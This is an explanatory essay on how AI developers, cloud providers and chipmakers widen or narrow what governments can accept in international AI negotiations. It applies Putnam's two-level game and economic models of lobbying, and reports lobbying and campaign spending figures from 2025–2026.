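# How technology companies shape what governments will accept in international AI negotiations

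## Two-level negotiations and the companies with a stake in them

Governments negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI) in several settings at once. They exchange safety commitments, such as promises that companies will test powerful models before release. They draft treaties, among them the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and trade rules that settle what one country may demand of another's software firms. They also bargain over export controls, which limit the sale of certain goods, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them, to certain countries. Researchers have also drafted agreements that would limit the development of the most capable systems. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, researchers recommend international agreements over domestic regulation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking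 compliance probably takes cooperation across borders, and because the harms of AI would not stay inside one country.

A government that wants an international AI agreement has to win support for it twice, first from foreign governments and then at home. Companies that train AI models, rent out computing power or make chips are among the strongest domestic interests, and they may enlarge or shrink the range of agreements their government can accept. The focus here is on companies headquartered in market democracies and on their home governments. Firms in these countries make their own investment decisions and can lobby openly, which makes their influence easier to trace than that of companies in China.

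### Putnam's two-level game

The standard account of how domestic and international bargaining fit together comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) starts from the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed there to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, US President Jimmy Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments carried out nearly all of it. Putnam argued that neither foreign pressure nor domestic politics alone could explain this. In each country, a minority within the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but had been too weak to get it. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, publicly posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured.

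Putnam divided international negotiations into two levels. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents at home decide whether to ratify it. This order is a simplification, since negotiators consult at home beforehand, and the expectation of a rejection can end the talks before anyone votes. Constituents can only accept or reject what the negotiators bring back, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other side. A country's win-set is the set of Level I agreements that would gain enough support at home without amendment. Two governments can conclude a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

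Suppose that countries A and B negotiate over how many days a developer must leave a new AI model with outside testers before releasing it. A's parliament will reject any period shorter than 30 days. B is home to most of the developers, and its legislature will accept up to 90. Any period from 30 to 90 days would pass in both countries, and if the negotiators split the difference, they settle on 60. Now B's developers persuade enough legislators to block anything above 60 days. The range shrinks to between 30 and 60 days, and the midpoint falls to 45, which is better for the developers. If the developers persuade the legislature to accept no more than 20 days, no period satisfies both countries and the talks fail.

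Putnam credited the idea behind the bargaining advantage in this example to the economist Thomas Schelling. American diplomats have used it often. During the talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly reminded Panama's negotiators that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Negotiators therefore have a motive to understate what their public or legislature would accept, and their counterparts often know too little about the other country's politics to tell. Loud opposition from a company can therefore strengthen its home government's bargaining position. But a government with a small win-set may also promise something in good faith and then fail to deliver it, which Putnam called involuntary defection, and a partner who fears this will demand more in return for signing.

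Constituents compare a proposed agreement with what they expect to happen if the negotiations fail, not with the deal they would like best. The less harm they expect from having no agreement, the smaller the win-set. If country A would otherwise close its market to untested models, some of B's developers would rather accept 75 days than lose their customers there, but if A would do nothing, they can hold out without that risk.

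*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two states racing to build advanced AI. Each state compares the value of an equal agreement, set at 1, with what it could expect outside the agreement, which depends on its chance of winning the race, the value it places on winning and the probability of a catastrophe. A state will stay out if it is far ahead, values winning highly and thinks catastrophe unlikely. But a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may still do better by joining, given plausible values for the other two quantities, and the state that is behind can offer concessions to bring the leader in. The United States would be the leader at present. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that US models are around seven months ahead of China's.

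This way of reasoning treats each state as a single player, which Putnam considered a mistake. The benefits of a deal and the costs of failing to reach one fall unevenly within a country, and approval depends on who bears them. A Chinese concession that greatly benefits the American economy as a whole might not win over any of the agreement's opponents. A smaller concession could secure approval if it went to an undecided company or ministry that was able to block the deal.

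In Putnam's account, diplomacy depends on the chief negotiator's own aims as well as domestic pressure, so a negotiator can refuse a deal that would pass at home. Putnam writes that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted, but President Woodrow Wilson refused them. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge the theory's picture of leaders who build coalitions at home for the agreements they seek abroad. For AI, the direct evidence is still thin. Commentators at Project Syndicate argued in August 2024 that the American and Chinese approaches to AI governance at home explained why talks between the two countries that May produced lukewarm statements. That fits Putnam's account, but rivalry between the two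 states could also explain the statements.

### Approval without a treaty

Many agreements between governments on AI never reach a legislature. In September 2026 the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and open a channel to discuss serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two countries also plan to share testing methods. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told a television interviewer that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation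 should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Arrangements like these still need ratification in Putnam's sense, which covers any decision at home, formal or informal, that an agreement needs before it can take effect. His example was a debtor country whose government negotiates an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund. If the labour unions then withhold the cooperation that the programme requires, ratification has failed, even though nobody voted. AI developers could be in the same position as those unions. A leader acting alone can issue a summit declaration about incidents, but much of the information about an incident would have to come from the company whose system caused it. Unless a law compels the company to report, ratification depends partly on whether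 it is willing to. Sharing test methods takes staff and money, so a legislature can block a promise to share them by not funding the work.

A promise to let another country buy advanced AI chips often means little until US officials license the sales, and the same officials can later tighten the terms without a vote in Congress. Bessent described the H200, a second-tier AI chip from the American company Nvidia, as the most advanced one that China could buy with licences. Officials tightened the terms in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule took effect three days after the government filed it.

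The rule was unilateral, but it changed what American negotiators could offer. Its origin illustrates Level II politics inside an executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued the rule, but BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though AsiaOne reports that he later played them down. Putnam recommended treating "the state" as a plural noun, and a company that wants a licence has reason to do the same and look for the department whose view is closest to its own.

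Officials can also avoid a fight over approval by keeping a subject out of the talks. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the new U.S.-China Board of Trade appeared to cover only "non-sensitive goods". According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, that phrase excluded advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls.

### Frontier developers, cloud providers and chipmakers

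The companies with most at stake fall into three kinds. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. An international limit on training would directly restrict their main product. Mandatory testing can delay a release and expose trade secrets, and liability rules would make developers pay for harm that their models cause. But developers also have reasons to want common rules. A limit that binds every competitor hurts a developer less than one that binds it alone, and a single test that many countries recognise is cheaper than separate national tests. *AI regulation*, an article on the political economy of such rules, describes a trade-off between fragmentation, where rules differ from country to country, and arbitrage, where companies exploit the differences. It suggests that this tension may lead to a push for common rules within clubs of countries.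 Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* goes further, arguing that companies can agree on technical standards even when their governments are at odds, because standards secure access to global markets. This argument applies poorly to limits on training, which would open no new market.

Cloud providers, the biggest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out computing power from large data centres. International rules affect where they must store data, how thoroughly they must check customers' identities and which foreign customers they may serve. A country that requires local storage forces them to build data centres there, so they gain from trade rules that forbid such requirements. Identity checks cost money and may drive customers to providers in countries that don't require them, so a provider that already performs checks has a reason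 to want them required everywhere.

A rule can both help and hurt a cloud provider, as the November 2026 controls show. They require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company. An American provider that builds a data centre in Malaysia may therefore avoid a licence requirement that a Malaysian rival has to meet, though it still faces the separate restriction on serving Chinese customers.

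Chipmakers depend on exports. Nvidia and AMD design AI chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits. Export controls take customers away from all of them, but a licence does not guarantee sales. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while Chinese firms tried to build their own chips. Governments that want to verify an agreement on AI may also ask for chips that report their location or limit their own use. Chipmakers would have to pay to design these features, and foreign buyers might distrust them, but a government that can track a chip may permit a sale it would otherwise forbid. Because the suppliers are in several countries, controls on chipmaking need approval from the Dutch government as well as the US government.

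Some companies belong to more than one kind. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all train frontier models, rent out computing power and design their own AI chips. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Such a company has to decide, for instance, whether it cares more about foreign cloud customers or about keeping computing power from foreign AI competitors. More than one government may also consult it. Putnam mentioned mining corporations that both the home and the host government consulted in private during the same negotiation. An American cloud provider with data centres in Europe or Southeast Asia could be in the same position.

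These conflicts are more visible between separate companies. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, while an American developer may prefer that its Chinese rivals have fewer of them. Putnam's arithmetic suggests that such divisions can sometimes help a negotiator. Suppose there are two possible agreements, one that allows chip sales with tracking and one that bans them. Weighted by political influence, 45 per cent of constituents would accept only the first, 45 per cent would accept only the second, and 10 per cent would prefer either to no agreement. Each agreement then has 55 per cent support against the no-agreement outcome, so both are in the win-set. If instead 90 per cent would accept only sales with tracking, the ban would no longer be in the win-set. The two agreements are both possible in the first case because 10 per cent of constituents would accept either. Without them, constituents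 would be evenly split and neither agreement would pass.

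## How lobbying widens or narrows what a government can accept

Economists have formally modeled lobbying in Putnam's two-level game. Their models cover tariffs and rules on products and factories, not AI, but they show under which assumptions companies widen or narrow their government's win-set.

### Contributions and public welfare

Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks*, start with leaders who want to please voters and also to collect campaign contributions. The leader of each country chooses trade policy to maximise

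G = ΣCᵢ + aW

G is the leader's political welfare. Cᵢ is the contribution from industry i's lobby, and Σ adds up the contributions from every industry with an organised lobby. W is the average welfare of people in the country, including their wages, profits, share of tariff revenue and benefits as consumers. The number a, which cannot be negative, is the value the leader puts on a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. If a is 4, the leader will adopt a policy that costs the public a dollar only if it brings in at least four dollars in contributions.

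The lobbies move first, each letting its own government know, usually by implication, how much it will contribute under each possible policy. In equilibrium, if a small change in policy would cost an industry a thousand dollars, its contribution falls by a thousand dollars. The leader therefore acts as if a dollar of income counted for 1 + a when it went to members of an organised lobby and for a when it went to anyone else. If a is 4, a dollar for lobby members counts for 25 per cent more than a dollar for the rest of the public.

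In a "trade war", each government sets its tariffs alone. A tariff rewards an organised industry at home and can also lower the price a large country pays foreigners for its imports. Each government responds to the tariff it expects from the other. Voters may then do better under a leader who cares little about them, because the foreign government expects that leader to support domestic industry aggressively and adjusts its own policy. Putnam saw a similar advantage in having a small win-set.

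In "trade talks", the two leaders settle on a deal that neither could improve without hurting the other, although their voters may still lose from it. Lobbies for the same industry in the two countries want opposite outcomes from the talks. If they have equal political power, their influence cancels out and prices end up where they would be under free trade. Otherwise the stronger lobby gains. A lobby is stronger if its industry produces more and if its country's leader puts less weight on public welfare. Grossman and Helpman also consider letting lobbies contribute to foreign politicians, in which case each industry would spend all its money on whichever government was easier to sway.

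In this model, a leader accepts any deal that gives a higher G than the trade war would, and nobody votes on the agreement. A leader who would do well in the trade war can demand more in the talks. Contributions therefore affect how much the leader values both a deal and the trade war.

### A limit on AI training in numbers

Suppose that two governments negotiate a limit on the training of AI models, and let s stand for its strictness. The limit brings everyone except the developers a gain of 10s − s². This gain rises at first, because the limit prevents accidents, and falls once s passes 5, because the limit also delays useful products. The developers lose 4s. Their home government multiplies that loss by a weight, w, and accepts the limit if

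10s − s² − 4ws ≥ 0, or s ≤ 10 − 4w

The other government insists on a strictness of at least 7. If w is 0, the home government accepts anything up to 10, and the two win-sets overlap from 7 to 10. If w is 0.5, the overlap shrinks to between 7 and 8. If w is 1, the home government accepts no more than 6 and the talks fail.

Now suppose that the developers would also lose 16 without a deal, perhaps because the other country would restrict their sales. The home government compares the limit with that loss, so the right-hand side of the condition becomes −16w instead of 0. At w = 1 it now accepts a strictness of up to 8, and the overlap returns. The developers still oppose a limit of 7, under which they lose 28. But they lose only 12 more than they would without a deal, and this additional loss is smaller than the public gain of 21.

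The developers would support a limit of 7 only if they stood to lose more than 28 from failure. If they stood to lose 55, a government that listened to them would accept stricter limits than one that ignored them.

| Weight on developers' losses (w) | Strictest limit accepted if failure costs developers nothing | If failure costs them 16 | If failure costs them 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
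| 0.5 | 8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 |

A government can have w = 1 without being under the developers' control. Economists usually count profits as part of a country's welfare, and by that standard w = 1 treats developers like everyone else. When failure costs the developers nothing, a limit of 7 makes the home country as a whole worse off, because the public gains 21 and the developers lose 28. Lobbying distorts the decision once it pushes w above 1. At w = 1.5, the government would refuse anything stricter than 4, even though limits between 4 and 6 would benefit the country. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that serves the industry at the public's expense.

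### Concessions made before anyone lobbies

The example treats the government as a single decision-maker. Buzard (2016), in *Trade Agreements in the Shadow of Lobbying*, separates the executive, which signs agreements, from the legislature, which can break them. The model runs as follows:

- The executives of two countries agree on tariffs.
- In each country, the industry that competes with imports decides how much to spend on persuading the legislature to break the agreement.
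- The legislature votes, and if it breaks the agreement, tariffs rise to the level of a trade war.

Buzard assumes that legislators favour the industry more than the executive does, as has usually been true of Congress and the president since the Second World War.

For any tariff in the agreement, the industry can work out how much it would have to spend on lobbying to turn the deciding legislator against the deal. It will spend that much if a trade war would raise its profits by more. The executives negotiating the agreement foresee this and raise the tariff until the industry would no longer profit from lobbying against the deal.

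In Buzard's numerical example, the executives would like a tariff of zero. Without lobbying, legislators would choose 0.05, and a trade war would lead to an expected tariff of 0.129. The executives write 0.106 into the agreement, more than twice what the legislators would choose without lobbying. At that tariff, the industry spends nothing on lobbying and the agreement survives. At 0.105, the industry would spend 0.0025 and the legislature would break the agreement.

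This version assumes that everyone can predict the vote. When they cannot, the executives may prefer a better agreement that could fail. If the range of possible votes is wide, they choose a tariff of 0.078, the industry lobbies a little, and the agreement has about an even chance of breaking. The executives thus knowingly accept the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection.

Buzard uses the model to explain the old puzzle of why American industries receive so much trade protection while spending so little on lobbying. Estimates for the mid-1980s put the economic waste from protection at 8 billion dollars a year or more, while lobbying on trade cost only about 200 million dollars a year in 1999–2001. About 15 per cent of industries receive protection without any apparent lobbying. Statistical tests of Grossman and Helpman's approach indicate that the US government values public welfare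 at least twenty times as much as contributions, which is hard to reconcile with so much protection. If negotiators give industries enough protection in advance, those industries can have strong influence even when they spend little on lobbying.

Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, find a similar effect in agencies that write rules. In their model, the agency wants regulation of strength x and the industry wants none. The final strength is x − β/(2α), where α measures how costly lobbying is for the industry and β measures how much trouble the lobbying causes the agency. If x is 6 and α is 1, the final strength is 4 after some lobbying when β is 4. When β is 12, the final strength is 0 and the industry doesn't need to lobby. Congress can offset this effect by choosing an agency that wants stricter regulation than Congress does.

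The same could happen with AI. Suppose the White House negotiates an agreement on reporting AI incidents and needs money from Congress to carry it out. If officials expect developers to get the funding blocked unless the agreement leaves out near misses, they may drop near misses before the talks end. Lobbying records would then show very little, just as they would if the developers had no objection to the agreement, so spending figures alone cannot show which explanation is right. It would help to know which clauses the negotiators removed, and whether they did so after hearing from companies.

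Visible lobbying can also understate opponents' influence. Buzard notes that the US trade agreement with Panama attracted a lot of lobbying in favour and almost none against, although many American industries kept their protection from imports. Buzard's explanation is that opponents stayed quiet because the agreement had already given them enough.

### Product standards and process standards

Tariffs set companies in different countries against each other, but regulations may not. Maggi and Ossa (2023), in *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation*, show that this difference changes how lobbying affects an agreement. They distinguish product standards, which set requirements for products when they are sold, from process standards, which govern how companies make them. Agreements on product standards deregulate too far and reduce welfare if producer lobbies are strong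 enough, whereas agreements on process standards tighten the rules and increase welfare.

*Are Trade Agreements Good For You?* (Maggi and Ossa, 2020), the working-paper version, sets out the reasoning in detail. The model assumes many small countries that have already abolished tariffs and apply the same standards to domestic and foreign firms. Each government gives profits a weight of 1 + γ, which corresponds to w in the example above, where γ is the strength of the lobbies.

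An emissions limit for cars is one example of a product standard. If one small country tightens its limit, carmakers can still sell elsewhere at the world price, so that country's buyers bear the whole cost and carmakers have nothing to gain from lobbying its government. But if many countries loosen their limits together, cars become cheaper, demand grows, and carmakers everywhere receive a higher price after compliance costs. Negotiations therefore give carmakers in all countries a common goal that no single small country could achieve for them.

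In this model, a moderate loosening can be good for the public. When one country tightens its limit, the world price of cars falls slightly, so people elsewhere buy more cars and pollute more. Governments acting alone ignore this effect and set limits that are too strict. An agreement between governments under no lobbying pressure would correct this, but strong lobbies cause governments to loosen the limits too much.

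An emissions limit for factories is a process standard, and the cost of tightening it falls on the country's own manufacturers. Their foreign competitors benefit because lower output in one country raises the world price, so each lobby wants lax rules at home and strict rules abroad. When governments act alone, strong lobbies get lax rules at home. In negotiations, the demands of lobbies in different countries partly cancel out, and the governments agree to tighten their rules together.

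Lobbies of moderate strength are an exception. Without lobbying, governments would set national process standards too strictly, so a moderately strong lobby can accidentally bring them close to the best level. An agreement may then make matters worse.

Businesses in real negotiations have formed the cross-border alliances that the model predicts. In *The Political Economy of Deep Integration*, Maggi and Ossa (2021) discuss the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a proposed agreement between the European Union and the United States. They cite the political scientist Alasdair Young, who found that American and European associations in cars, chemicals, finance and other industries had submitted joint proposals, and that almost no business group opposed the talks. Maggi and Ossa warn against treating this as proof of harm, because strong lobbies have reason to support agreements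 on both kinds of standard, and joint lobbying does damage only when it seeks looser rules.

### Which AI rules resemble each kind

Applying the distinction between product and process standards to AI is an inference. A requirement that a chatbot pass a safety test before anyone can sell it in a country looks like a product standard, and so does a requirement to label AI-generated images. Both apply to any developer that sells there, wherever it trained its model. A cap on the computing power used in training and a rule on protecting a model from theft during development look like process standards.

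If the analogy holds, strong developers in different countries will work together for lighter safety tests. Their influence would add agreements on weak tests to their governments' win-sets and remove agreements on strict ones. With training limits, each developer would most want the limits to bind its foreign competitors. A government might then accept a shared limit that its own developers would not let it impose alone.

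Some rules fit neither category, such as Maggi and Ossa's example of a ban on selling goods made with child labour, which regulates production by controlling sales. An AI equivalent would be a ban on selling any model whose developer did not assess the risks during training. Foreign developers would have to change how they work in order to sell, so the rule would not favour them the way an ordinary process standard does. Developers everywhere might join in opposing it.

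The model also assumes many small countries, which doesn't fit AI well. The United States is home to several of the leading developers, and its rules alone can change world demand. Maggi and Ossa expect product agreements to do less harm among large countries, because lobbies there have already pushed national standards in the wrong direction and an agreement would worsen them less. The model also has no large companies that could use regulation against smaller ones. A big developer may welcome an expensive safety test that a start-up can't afford, in which case producers would no longer agree on what they want from a product standard.

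Buyers in the model do not care how clean a product is, but banks and hospitals may well pay more for a reliable AI system. A common test that proved reliability could increase demand, which would give developers a reason to support stricter testing.

Developers also save money by selling one version of a model everywhere. In *Harmonization...What Else?*, Maggi and Mrázová (2024) assume that companies pay a fixed cost to meet different national standards. Countries may then adopt the same standard without an agreement, even when different standards would be better for them. They find only limited support for the complaint that corporate lobbying leads to harmful harmonisation.

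A more serious problem is that the harm in Maggi and Ossa's model stays in the country that buys or makes the product, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people anywhere. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, shows how this affects national policy. Suppose there are five identical countries, and each unit of safety effort by any of them is worth 3 to every country. If the marginal cost starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each unit, a country acting alone provides 2 units, but each would have to provide 14 to maximise their joint benefit. National rules are then much too weak even without lobbying, so an agreement that companies have weakened may still be an improvement. Maggi and Ossa accept that cross-border harm could make a product agreement beneficial overall, but they expect lobbying to reduce the benefit.

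The analogy is weaker still for chips, which are an input to AI models. Maggi and Ossa suggest that suppliers and their customers may disagree about standards for such inputs. Chipmakers might accept a rule requiring every AI chip to report its location in return for permission to export more, while developers might oppose it because it would raise the price of chips.

A government also has less reason to protect a factory's profits when foreigners own it, so it sets stricter process standards. Malaysia might regulate an American company's data centre more strictly than a Malaysian company's if it could do so without losing the investment. Where lobbies are strong, an international agreement would then have less laxity in national rules to correct.

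### When companies widen or narrow a win-set

Companies have reason to lobby for an agreement if they prefer it to no agreement, and against it if they prefer no agreement. Their lobbying widens the government's win-set if it leads the government to accept an agreement it would otherwise have refused, and narrows the win-set if it leads the government to refuse one it would otherwise have accepted.

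Whether companies support an agreement therefore depends largely on what they expect if the talks fail. An agreement can look better to them if the alternative is a stricter law at home or a closed foreign market. An agreement that binds their foreign competitors will attract them only if they believe other governments will enforce it.

The same company may both widen and narrow its government's win-set in a single negotiation. For example, a developer could support an agreement on a common safety test but oppose one that let governments stop a release. Saying only that the company "supports international regulation" would miss this difference.

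When companies disagree, their influence may cancel out, as it does between equally powerful lobbies in Grossman and Helpman's model of trade talks. But this requires both sides to organise. If chipmakers lobby against an agreement and the developers who would benefit from it do not lobby for it, the government's win-set will narrow even if both groups have the same amount at stake.

A narrower win-set can weaken a deal without blocking it, as in the earlier example of testing periods. Raising w from 0 to 0.5 moves the midpoint of the overlap on training limits from 8.5 to 7.5.

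Lobbying can also give leaders a reason to seek an agreement. Harstad notes that interest groups may lead policymakers to sign treaties to commit themselves. Buzard's executives benefit in this way. The tariff in their agreement is higher than they would like but lower than the one the legislature would impose in a trade war. A president who expected future lobbying to weaken AI safety rules might sign a treaty now for the same reason.

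A wider win-set is not always good for the public, either. DeRemer (2023) argues in a preliminary paper, *Exporter Influence, Globalization Backlash, and Rules vs. Power-Based Trade Agreements*, that exporters can push governments to open markets further than voters want. In one illustration, governments give the profits of import-competing industries a weight of 1.2 and those of exporters 1.1, and agree on tariffs of about 0.01. If voters gave exporters' profits no extra weight, DeRemer's formula would put their preferred tariff at about 0.04. Cloud providers might similarly help a government accept a trade agreement that prevents it from regulating foreign AI services, even if most citizens would rather it kept that power.

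### What the models leave out

Besides making contributions, companies can influence governments because they know things that governments do not. Groll and O'Halloran observe that an agency that relies on industry advice may in effect hand over part of its rule-making power. Expertise can narrow a win-set without changing how much officials care about companies. Suppose developers persuade their government that a training limit will cost them 6s when the true figure is 4s. At w = 0.5, the strictest limit the government would accept falls from 8 to 7. But a developer could also widen the win-set by showing officials a cheap way to check that foreign competitors comply.

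Most of these models treat voters only as people who gain or lose money. TTIP had strong business support on both sides of the Atlantic and still stalled. Maggi and Ossa report that more than 3 million people in Europe signed a campaign against it, and that about 250,000 marched in Berlin in 2015 against TTIP and a similar agreement with Canada. Some opponents worried about safety and environmental rules. Maggi and Ossa think economic interests probably don't fully explain such protests, and they suggest nationalism and hostility towards big business as other possible causes. An AI agreement that every large developer supported could fail in the same way.

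Grossman and Helpman's model also omits national security. Its leaders care about contributions and public welfare, with no separate interest in staying ahead of a rival. A government that fears China's military use of AI might turn down chip sales that would please its companies and enrich its citizens. It might also reject a training limit that its companies were willing to accept. An observer who ignored security could mistakenly attribute either decision to lobbying.

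Uncertainty about harm may be the largest gap between the model and AI. The politicians in Buzard's model do not know how a vote will go, but they know how each tariff would affect prices and profits. Nobody can estimate the public gain from a limit on AI training with similar confidence, so a government's beliefs about the danger may matter as much as the weight it puts on companies' losses. A serious accident might convince a government that the gain was 14s − s² instead of 10s − s². With w = 1 and no cost to developers if the talks failed, the strictest limit it would accept would then rise from 6 to 10, even if the developers lobbied exactly as before.

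## Lobbying budgets, campaign money and how influence is measured

Companies that want to change their government's position on an international rule can hire lobbyists who know the officials and legislators concerned, and pay trade associations that speak for a whole industry. The lobbyists seek meetings, often bringing suggested wording for a bill or regulation. Before an election, companies and their executives may also pay for advertising that helps friendly candidates. Public records cover the hiring of lobbyists and the election advertising fairly well, but they cover the meetings poorly and the suggested wording hardly at all.

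### What companies spend on lobbying

US companies that employ lobbyists must file a quarterly report estimating what they spent on lobbying. It lists the subjects and bills their lobbyists worked on and the agencies and chambers of Congress they contacted, but omits the positions they took and usually the names of the officials. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. They received a record $37.2 million of that in the fourth quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier.

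Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) both examine lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026. Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in US politics, and Axios is a news outlet.

| Company | Issue One | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million | $5.99 million |
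| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | nearly $2 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | – |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

Amazon is among the technology companies that spend the most on lobbying. It spent $4.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

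The six companies in the table paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, by Issue One's count, or about one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 and Meta had 86. Thirty-one of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six, so one lobbyist may speak for companies that want different things. Fortune (2026) reported that the six had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, including 88 for Alphabet.

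Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the big technology firms in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reported in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million.

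The two groups must have counted different things. A company's own report should include what it pays outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same money as income, so adding the two together counts it twice. Whether or not this explains the gap, it is large enough that only figures from the same count are safe to compare.

European figures are even rougher, because companies give the EU's transparency register only a single annual estimate, reported as a range. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries and put annual spending on EU lobbying at about €10 million for Meta, €7 million each for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and €4.5 million for Google. All five companies have their headquarters in the United States, so when the US negotiates with the EU, they are lobbying the other side. If they persuade the EU to ask for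 less, a deal may become possible without any change in the American win-set.

### Trade associations, meetings and draft text

A trade association lets companies share the cost of lobbying, and it can present one company's aims as those of an industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents American chip companies. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, a longtime board member of the association, helped direct the association's lobbying to preserve sales to China. A former association official said Teter had co-opted it, according to *Brian Mast* (Turner, 2026), a summary of the CBS report. Nvidia states in its public engagement policy that belonging to an association, or even sitting on its board, does not mean the company agrees with the association's positions.

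CBS News valued the whole lobbying effort at nearly $10.5 million. Nvidia's own team reported $4.97 million for 2025, and the association spent $1.8 million, its highest ever. Pritchard (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* that the source of the remaining $3.7 million does not appear in the filings.

The filings show that companies lobby on international matters, but seldom show what outcome they want. Nvidia's reports name bills on chip exports. In mid-2025 Meta listed digital trade and Amazon listed trade, according to Axios (2025). Anthropic listed export controls in the second quarter of 2026, and its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The two departments have differed over chip restrictions.

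But "export controls" in Anthropic's report could refer to two different things. One is the limit on chip sales to China, which affects Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The other is a set of controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic itself in June 2026, which took its models offline and led to what Axios called a scramble to negotiate. A company could easily want the first tightened and the second lifted, but its filing would use the same term for both.

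Wording suggested by a company leaves even less of a trace, because a legislator or official who adopts it doesn't have to credit the company. The company's role usually becomes public through a leak or an opponent. Issue One alleges, for example, that Meta worked behind the scenes for a clause in a US child-safety bill that would have given its industry complete immunity from claims over child safety and privacy. Meta's quarterly report would show only the name of the bill. Wording in an international agreement is even harder to trace to a company, since negotiators often keep their drafts secret.

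### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Lobbyists try to influence people already in office, while campaign money can change who holds office, and so who will vote on a treaty or fund a testing programme. Much of this money goes through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats for the November 2026 midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

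Leading the Future, one of two networks that spent against each other, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The network wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. It also opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). That argument could easily be used against an agreement that limited American training runs.

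Public First wants stronger safeguards. It is centred on a non-profit, Public First Action, which has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million in two donations, Earle reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026).

Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own groups, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, according to Issue One (2025). The groups focus on state politics, so the totals for Congress don't include their spending.

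By June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on campaigns, and groups that favoured fewer restrictions on industry had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). These figures contradict an advocate of AI regulation who had told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

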